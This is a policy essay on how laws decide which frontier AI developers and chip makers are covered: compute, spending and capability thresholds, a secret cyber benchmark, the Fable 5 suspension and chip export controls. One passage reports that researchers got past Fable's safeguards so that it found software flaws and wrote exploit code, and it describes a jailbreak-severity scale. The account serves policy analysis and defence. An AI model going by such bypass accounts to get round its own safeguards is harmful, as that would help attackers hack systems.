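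The true rate is uncertain, and the gap between the three-fold and six-fold estimates grows from a factor of 4 after two years to a factor of 16 after four. Pistillo and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to measure efficiency, partly because the result depends on which performance test they use. One proposed remedy, "effective compute", would adjust the threshold for efficiency gains, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. The law might specify 10^25 operations at 2023 levels of efficiency, for example, but applying that threshold would require an estimate of efficiency gains, which researchers don't agree on.

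The largest training runs keep growing, so more models pass any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about four-fold a year and that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training models for release. They divided the training share among large and small models in roughly the proportions of 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

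| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method by using it to estimate the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every true value fell within the range. This is a weak test because they built the method on data from the same years. For the end of 2024, the method gave 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch AI had found 24, though Kumar and Manning had fixed the size of that year's largest model in advance. By April 2025, the count was about 30 above 10^25 and 2 above 10^26. A longer Epoch AI list, probably from mid-2025, has 33 above 10^25, which already reaches the bottom of the range forecast for the end of that year. These early counts fit the forecast,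 but they don't show whether the steep rise it predicts for 2027 and 2028 will happen. The median forecasts may also be too low, because the database behind them includes only notable models.

The table counts models, and one laboratory can release several in a year, so a law that places duties on developers would cover fewer firms than models. The regulator would still have more reports to read each year. Epoch AI concludes from its projections that governments will have to either cope with many qualifying models or raise their thresholds.

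Raising the threshold would reduce the workload, but it would also miss more of the capable models trained with less compute. By 2028, a threshold of 10^26 could cover dozens of ordinary commercial models and miss a model from a smaller training run that has the skills that worried officials in 2026. Arnold and Bernardo call errors in both directions at once "truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible". They want every law to include a way to update its definitions, with regular reviews and a purpose clause that limits how far an agency can extend the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the agency can only raise the threshold, so it could exclude the ordinary models but could not bring in the model that the threshold missed.

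A threshold could instead move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would cover about 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of roughly 6 to 35. The regulator could fix the cut-off for three months at a time, so that developers would know whether the rule applied to them. Hooker suggests covering a top percentile of each year's models, judged on several measures of performance as well as compute. But if developers released thousands of tiny models, the top 1 percent would grow to include models that nobody was worried about.

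*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) doesn't use compute to define frontier AI. It counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This definition handles efficiency gains well, since a model trained with little compute still qualifies if it performs well enough. But any threshold that moves with the frontier will eventually stop covering a model that is as dangerous as ever. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a rival builds a better model. Moving thresholds therefore work well in rules meant for learning about new risks, but badly in controls on known dangers.

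### What the total leaves out

A developer can give a small model some of the skills of a large one through distillation, which means training it on the large model's answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this can keep a capable model below a threshold entirely, and adds that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That total left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek had used to improve V3.

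The estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations has the same gap because it covers only the main training run, but this may not change the result. The omitted work would have had to use about twice as many operations as the main run to bring V3 above 10^25, and about 29 times as many to bring it above 10^26. DeepSeek did not publish enough information to rule out that V3 exceeded the lower threshold.

Developers can also improve a model after training by giving it more computing power when it runs. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally do better with more time. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that training thresholds ignore this, and calls them useful for screening models early but not for governing what happens afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues report that improvements made after the main training can help a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase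 in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 operations and given every improvement could match one trained with 10^26 operations and given none.

The developer of the larger model can use the same improvements. Arnold and Bernardo observe that, given the same computing power to answer a question, a model with more training compute still tends to do better than one with less. Training compute therefore remains a decent guide to which laboratory is ahead. But whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing depends on its absolute level of skill, not its rank, so training compute predicts this poorly.

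The last gap is in how the law counts computation. Suppose a developer trains three versions of a model with 4 × 10^25 operations each and releases the best. The developer isn't covered if the law counts only the released version, but is covered if it counts the whole project, which used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Casper and colleagues would count the whole project, including discarded versions, work on the training data and any model used as a teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended leaving out discarded branches and repeated computations, an exclusion that Casper and colleagues call a loophole.

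They would allow some exclusions. A developer could leave out open models and data that it got free from others, because anyone could have used them and their true cost is often impossible to trace. It would still have to count anything it had openly released itself in the previous six months or so, since otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and restart its count from zero. Work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, would not count, because counting it would give a developer just under the threshold a reason to skimp on safety. Developers would have to explain their choices in an itemised report, and regulators would revise the rules every few months. These rules would close many loopholes, but they would also make the threshold much more complicated, and legislators were attracted to it because it was a simple number.

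### Regulating the firm instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose avoiding most of this by deciding coverage according to the firm. Their *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which Dean Ball co-wrote before he joined the White House science office, argues roughly as follows:

1. Regulators need a proxy for danger. Nobody can yet say with confidence which traits make a model dangerous, and a rule that applied only to models with such traits would give developers a reason not to look for them.
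2. Training compute is becoming a worse proxy. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from thinking longer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and was almost certainly below 10^26.
3. Compute is also hard to define. Legislators would have to decide, for example, how to count a model that keeps learning after its release, or one whose design came from another AI system. Different states could give different answers.
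4. Some serious risks don't come from any single model. A developer might lose the secret of a training method to a spy, hire a saboteur, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system.
5. Regulating the uses of AI instead would burden far more people. A Texas bill on AI in important decisions might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.
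6. The firms at the frontier are few, perhaps five to ten in the United States, and they change more slowly than their models. American law already supervises banks and insurers as firms, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can make a safe product risky overnight.

They conclude that coverage should depend on a firm's own characteristics. Their sample text covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They stress that the figure is only illustrative. The FRONTIER Act later used the same figure as one part of its test for large developers.

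If some risks don't come from a single model, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, then a law should regulate the developer's conduct as a whole, including how it vets staff and protects secrets. But this doesn't establish their conclusion that spending should decide which developers are covered. They acknowledge that a statute could use a compute threshold to select developers and then place duties on the entire firm. California's SB 53 already does this to some extent. The case for a spending test therefore has to rest on the weaknesses of compute as a threshold and on the stability of firms.

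Spending is also hard to define. The sample text counts money spent on models meant to show reasoning or adaptability comparable to typical human cognition, which a company could dispute more easily than a FLOP count. This matters a good deal for a firm that spends $1.1 billion, but less for the leading firms if the threshold is far below what they spend, because a firm that spends $20 billion will be covered under any reasonable definition.

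A more serious objection is that a small firm could build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest firms won't be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, but argue it will still be necessary because the most advanced systems will bring new risks that somebody has to investigate. For the models behind the frontier, they admit they have no very good answer. They suggest making hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure more resistant to attack, and they mention limits on possessing powerful models, which they fear would threaten personal liberty. A government worried about cheap models will find little help in this reply.

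A firm can't avoid a spending threshold by renting chips, since payments to a cloud provider count as spending. But it can stay below the threshold by downloading an open model or distilling a rival's, which can give it most of the capability without most of the cost. Strict security at the leading laboratories would make theft harder and might make large-scale distillation easier to spot, but it wouldn't stop firms from copying models whose developers publish the weights. A firm might also divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier any such attempt would be obvious.

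A high spending threshold exempts small firms, which largely meets the common criticism that regulation protects incumbents because only large firms can afford the lawyers. The threshold could still discourage a firm that is about to cross it from growing, depending on what duty it triggers. Hardly any firm with a $1 billion research budget will stop growing to avoid publishing a safety plan. But if the duty is to get a licence for every model, a firm spending $900 million might well hold back, and the firms already above the threshold would face one less rival.

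### Five firms

Five invented firms show how the tests differ. Assume that a firm's compute includes only its own operations, as in California.

- Larkspur, the laboratory with no revenue, trained one of the world's best models with 3 × 10^26 operations and spent $2 billion on AI last year.
- Harbottle is a supermarket chain with $40 billion in annual revenue. It spent $200 million on one general-purpose model, which took 1.5 × 10^26 operations and performs about as well as the best models of two years ago.
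- Tarn publishes the weights of its models. Its latest took 3.3 × 10^24 operations and is less than a year behind the best. The company spent $150 million on AI last year and had revenue of $20 million.
- Pellworth fine-tunes another company's open model to answer questions about tax. It used 10^23 operations and spent $3 million. Its version keeps the general skills of the original, which is less than a year behind the best.
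- Corvane is a leading laboratory that trained its newest model with 10^27 operations. It has $30 billion in annual revenue and spends $25 billion a year on AI.

| Test | Larkspur | Harbottle | Tarn | Pellworth | Corvane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Compute above 10^26 *and* revenue above $500 million | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AI spending above $1 billion a year | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
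| Compute *and* AI spending | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Compute *or* AI spending | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Performance within a year of the best | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compute *and* performance | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Compute *or* performance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

California's test for large developers, which combines compute and revenue, gives the strangest result, covering a supermarket with a mediocre model but leaving out Larkspur. Requiring only one of the two would bring Larkspur in, but also every company with more than $500 million in revenue, including those that have never trained a model. Revenue is therefore useful only as an additional condition that narrows a rule.

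A threshold on AI spending can pick out the developers that matter, because a firm that spends $1 billion on AI is at least in the right industry. Casper and colleagues recommend separate triggers for cost and compute, so that passing either is enough. A developer can lower one total by raising the other. For example, it can replace expensive human-written data, which takes no compute to produce, with cheap machine-generated data, which takes a lot. When either trigger is enough, a developer can't escape the rules by keeping only one total low. The drawback is that the rules cover Harbottle again.

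Using compute as a first filter has the same effect as requiring a model to pass both the compute and performance tests. Officials test the performance only of models above the compute threshold. Harbottle fails that test and is sensibly excluded, but nobody tests Tarn's model. To reach Tarn through compute alone, the government would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will already be above 10^25 by the end of 2026, and a threshold about a third as high would cover more.

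Whether it matters that Tarn is missing depends on the duty. A duty to protect model weights from theft should cover Larkspur and Corvane, but not Tarn, which gives its weights away, or Pellworth, which started from weights that anyone can download. The spending test selects only Larkspur and Corvane, and so does compute combined with performance. A duty to have models tested for dangerous skills before release should also cover Tarn, perhaps most of all, because it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

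No test in the table selects Larkspur, Tarn and Corvane alone. The performance test comes closest, but it also covers Pellworth and, in practice, thousands of other firms that make small changes to good open models. A rule could exempt firms that add little to a model already on the market, but that would also exempt a firm that removes the model's safeguards. Arnold and Bernardo suggest treating similar models as one model for paperwork duties, and extending coverage to modified and distilled versions when a rule aims to prevent a specific harm. Pellworth would then not have to file the paperwork, but the rules would still cover the firm that removes the safeguards.

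## Can officials decide model by model which developers are covered?

Officials can test each model and apply a rule only to the ones that prove dangerous. The United States has been trying this since June 2026, using a test of how well a model can hack. This method can cover models that a compute threshold misses and exempt large models that pose no risk. But the government has kept its criterion secret, and both times it held back a leading model, it acted weeks before its own tests were due.

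### The covered frontier model

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber skills. They also had to decide how high a model must score to become a "covered frontier model". The order contains no figure for compute, revenue or spending, so coverage depends on the score alone.

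A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which testers score models. A cyber benchmark might test whether a model can find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it, and then move through the network behind it. Outsiders don't know which tasks are in this one or what the pass mark is.

The order describes a voluntary procedure:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
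2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and officials together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* recounts that a draft of the order asked for up to 90 days before public release, and that the administration shortened this after industry objected.

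The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The order gives no reason for choosing the NSA director. The most likely reason is that the NSA already breaks into foreign networks and its staff hold the clearances needed to run secret tests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the decision lies with an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is not entirely clear from the order's wording whether the director sets only the threshold or also rules on each model. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* reads it as requiring a ruling on each model.

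One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The clause limits what officials can do under the order but does not affect any licensing power they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used such a power ten days later.

The White House met its August deadline but would not reveal what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it, and CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release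 the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its new model, Astra, and called the process "productive".

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who would use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

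An administration official told Axios that the government first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed (*Scoop*, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

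*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the episode, says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials supplied evidence only verbally. Anthropic tested the Amazon findings itself and reported that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If those tests are right, the order kept foreigners from using a skill that they could easily get elsewhere.

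The government may have had a different worry. Fable is Mythos with safeguards added, and Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Because one bypass was found within three days, an official could reasonably worry less about what it produced than that a more serious one might follow. Anthropic replies that it had set the safeguards to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, that the bypass reached only into this margin, and that no tester had found a general way to unlock the model's dangerous skills. It adds that government testers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This is good evidence that the Amazon finding was minor, but it comes from the company with the most to lose. Commerce gave no reasons, so nobody outside could compare its case with Anthropic's.

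On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter that stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks ordinary coding requests more often.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted under export control law, using an "is informed" letter, by which BIS tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses it. Just Security noted at the time that Commerce had often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. They take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power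 Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export control law unprecedented.

The letter cited two legal provisions, and neither fits well. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether his department had followed the consultation process that this section requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

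A more basic question is whether anything was exported. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count, but Fable users send questions and get answers without ever seeing the weights. BIS has traditionally regarded cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release of it.

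Commerce's best reply is that a rival with enough of Fable's answers could use them to train a copy, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the reply weak, because the rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. But Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote about the order in Lawfare before the letter became public, found the government's legal framework at least "facially plausible". Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June, arguing partly that access is not a release. Commerce dropped the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

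The House members also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had judged all of them by the same standard. These questions matter more than the statutory ones for deciding which developers to cover, because even a lawful order would be arbitrary if it applied to one developer for a capability that several others were selling.

### Requests that are hard to refuse

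Later in June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request and limited the first release to a small group of vetted partners, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also describes a request, and neither report mentions a formal order. Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but, more than a month before the framework was due, objected to "the government picking the customers". The choice of trusted partners is the third step of the procedure in Executive Order 14409.

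OpenAI was therefore legally free to launch, but it was deciding whether to do so within weeks of seeing a competitor refuse a similar request and lose its two best models. No official is known to have threatened OpenAI with a similar letter, and the company may have thought the delay sensible anyway. Still, a request is harder to refuse when the department making it has just shown that it can impose a licence requirement in an afternoon.

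Anthropic's position since 30 June is similarly mixed. The licence requirement was compulsory while it lasted. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter withdrawing it, in which Lutnick recorded that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to tell the government of malicious activity, and to work with it on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models". Anthropic presents much the same list as commitments of its own, including early government access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. No statute obliges it to keep these commitments, but its promise is on record, and Commerce could send another letter imposing a licence requirement, as it recently did.

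The reviews since August look more voluntary. A developer that declines one breaks no law, and no penalty for declining has become public.

### Six signatures

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, covers the firms that signed it. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the signatories are Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and the agreement seems to have no legal force. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, and bring in independent auditors. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended.

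Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of four senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Nothing published at its launch gave it power to enforce the accord, but by mid-October it had told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, suggested that auditors might report to company boards while officials could still verify the findings and take enforcement action (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

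The Force met the signatories on 3 December, and the White House announced dates afterwards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the firms have settled the standards to be audited.

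The December deadline applies only to the companies that signed, and they are bound only by their word, though it is sometimes mistaken for an order to all frontier developers. A list of volunteers leaves obvious gaps if it is used to decide who is covered. It includes Nvidia, which mainly designs chips, but omits Microsoft, which was important enough for the August briefing on model reviews. Larkspur, the imaginary laboratory with no revenue and one of the world's best models, would have no obligation to the government unless it was invited to the White House and accepted. The companies that most need an auditor are also probably not the most willing to accept one.

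### What a capability test gets right

Testing models directly avoids several of the errors that compute thresholds produce. A cyber benchmark would cover the small model from Tarn, the invented open-weight developer, if the model were good enough at hacking, and would exclude Harbottle's large but mediocre one. Direct tests could also distinguish between two real models, Fable and Mythos. They share the same training, so a compute threshold would treat them alike, even though only one had strong safeguards.

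In that example, the result also depends on whether testers score the bare model or the product with its safeguards on, which the order's public text doesn't specify. A rule against theft should use the bare model's score, because a thief who takes the weights can remove the safeguards, but a rule about who may use the product should take the safeguards into account. A benchmark that confused the two scores would either treat Fable as if it were as dangerous as Mythos or give Mythos's weights too little protection.

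The test measures only hacking ability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but wrote mediocre code, would not be a covered frontier model under the order. Officials could add benchmarks for biology and other fields, but each would need its own experts and threshold.

The larger gap is that developers have to come forward themselves, so the government learns only about the models of firms that want to cooperate. Tarn could publish its weights without telling anyone. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview of the framework, so a developer like Tarn might not know what it was declining.

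### Planning around a secret

A developer knows in advance how much compute it will use, but it doesn't know how its model will score on a test it has never seen, and it can't take the test until it has a model to submit. Suppose a developer spends $300 million on a model and promises it to customers for 1 March. If the NSA designates the model in February, the developer has to either delay the launch or skip a review that the government plainly wants. A large company can absorb a month's delay more easily than a small one that needs the revenue.

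The order partly addresses this by letting developers ask about models still in training, so a laboratory could get an early warning by submitting a half-trained version. The warning would be uncertain, because skills can appear late in training. A model can also improve after release, so officials who run a benchmark only once could clear a model in March that should be covered by September.

Secrecy favours the firms that officials choose to brief. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that wasn't briefed would struggle to judge whether to opt in. Critics cited in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) warned that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Stan reports that a coalition of the left and right has asked for the framework to be published.

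A secret finding is also very hard to dispute. A developer would need to know the tasks, the score and the threshold to show that the NSA had scored its model wrongly, and some of its engineers may lack the clearance to see any of them. The order expressly gives companies no right they could enforce in court. Other laws may still allow a challenge, as Anthropic's separate fight over its exclusion from Pentagon contracts suggests.

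### Publishing the standard and hiding the questions

There are fair reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Tech Policy Press grants that classifying it keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Developers might also train their models to do badly on the benchmark's tasks if they had seen them.

These reasons support keeping the test questions secret, but they are much weaker as reasons for hiding the standard. Examination boards publish the syllabus while keeping the exam questions secret. The government could announce, for example, that it will designate any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help in at least one attempt out of ten. It could also publish who decides, how soon, and what evidence the developer will get. The test tasks would stay classified, and developers could have a few employees with security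 clearances check the scoring. Foreign intelligence services would learn roughly what worries the US government, but they could probably have guessed that already.

Some work on a common standard has begun. After the Fable episode, Anthropic started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two but might score fairly high on the third, since it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The June draft did not explain how to combine the four scores into one decision, so two officials could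 still have disagreed about Fable, but Anthropic, Congress and other developers could have checked what they disagreed about. A government body would need to adopt and revise the scale, because the companies now drafting it would otherwise be setting the standard for their own products.

A published standard won't anticipate every danger, so officials will sometimes need to act on one it doesn't cover. Anthropic accepts this much, and wrote on the day of the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process with clear and fair rules. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is one template for such a process. A provisional order could have kept Fable offline for the same 18 days, but Commerce would have had to defend its finding of imminent catastrophic risk at a hearing if Anthropic had asked for one. The finding would have been hard to defend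 because Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code.

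## Which chip designers, manufacturers and toolmakers are covered?

US export controls apply to hardware firms based on what they ship. Any company, from Nvidia to a two-person reseller, needs a BIS licence to send even one controlled chip to China. The revenue and spending tests used for AI developers don't apply. The hard questions are which chips to control and how to apply American rules to a factory in Taiwan. Since January 2025, coverage has also depended on who designed a chip, because a foundry often can't tell how powerful its customer's design is.

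### Measuring a chip

The rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length makes different chips comparable. The fastest version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

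989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high as these, which the chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data, but the rules ignore those speeds. As a rough check, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP, the limit in the new data centre rule, equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each.

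A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split one large processor into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and the customer could wire them together. The H100's area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. The current thresholds date from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A data centre chip is controlled if it fits any row of this table.

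| Band | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The codes are entries in the US list of controlled goods. For chips not designed or marketed for data centres, only the TPP limit of 4,800 applies. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, exceeded it, so Nvidia made a slower version for China with a TPP of about 4,700.

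Nvidia's H20, a data centre chip for the Chinese market, falls just under both limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, below the limit of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, similar to the H100's, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a chip of 700 square millimetres, the density would have been 3.4 and the chip would have needed a licence.

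TPP also leaves out memory. The H20 moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which matters a good deal when a finished model is answering questions. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway. Companies can plan around a threshold they know in advance, but they can also design chips to stay under it.

### How the rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

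Most advanced chips never pass through the United States on their way to a buyer in Asia. BIS reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign goods made with American technology. The chain is short:

1. An American company writes chip design software or builds a machine for making chips.
2. A foundry in Taiwan uses that machine to make a chip, perhaps from a design drawn up with that software.
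3. The chip is now a "direct product" of American technology. If it is above the thresholds, US export rules apply to it.
4. The foundry needs a BIS licence to send the chip to China, just as a seller in Texas would.

BIS (2025) says in the foundry rule described below that it is extremely challenging to make a chip that exceeds the thresholds without American technology, software and tools. If so, the foreign direct product rule covers practically every such chip outside China. The chip also stays under US control after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so server makers are covered too. The November 2026 rule kept all of these controls in place.

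Controls that depend on the use of American technology would not reach a Chinese foundry that could make advanced chips with only Chinese machines and software. In that case, BIS would have to rely on its other controls.

### The foundry rule

The thresholds work only if the company shipping a chip knows the chip's TPP. Nvidia knows it, but a foundry may have little to go on besides what its customer says. In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product that has more than 50 billion transistors and uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips use.

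BIS later acknowledged several gaps in that warning. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the TPP thresholds. A customer could order a piece of silicon just below the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Some contracts barred the foundry from looking at the design files, which don't always reveal a chip's performance. BIS had also seen Chinese buyers use intermediaries and shell companies. TSMC had made chips for a designer called Sophgo, and they matched one found in a Huawei processor.

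The foundry rule, effective from 16 January 2025, therefore starts from a presumption against the customer. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* sets out the ways around it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The foundry checks which manufacturing process it is using. The rule applies to logic chips (chips that compute, as opposed to memory) made on the "16/14 nanometre node" or a more advanced one, or with transistors that are not flat.
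2. The foundry must presume that such a chip belongs in the upper band of the table and is meant for data centres.
3. The presumption lapses if the chip's designer is "approved" or "authorised".
4. It also lapses if the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the transistor count is below a limit. An approved OSAT company can make the same attestation. The limit is 30 billion transistors, but for chips without HBM it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
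5. If none of these applies, the foundry must treat the chip as controlled.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, while the processor in a 2023 iPhone has 19 billion, so the limit separates typical phone chips from large AI chips. Transistor count is a crude proxy for performance, much as training compute is for a model's abilities. BIS chose it because the foundry knows its own process and can confirm the count with the packager without trusting the designer.

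An approved designer has applied to BIS and passed a review by a committee of officials, who add its name to a public list. An authorised designer qualifies by meeting published criteria. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, two overlapping lists of mostly close American partners. It must not be located in Macau or a D:5 country, or have an ultimate parent there. It must also give the foundry information about its chips and customers, which the foundry reports to BIS.

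Authorised status is meant to be temporary. Under the original rule, designers had to apply for approval by 13 April 2026 to keep it. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. After that date, an applicant stays authorised for only 180 days from when it applied, so a designer that applies on the last day has until about the end of June 2027 to win approval.

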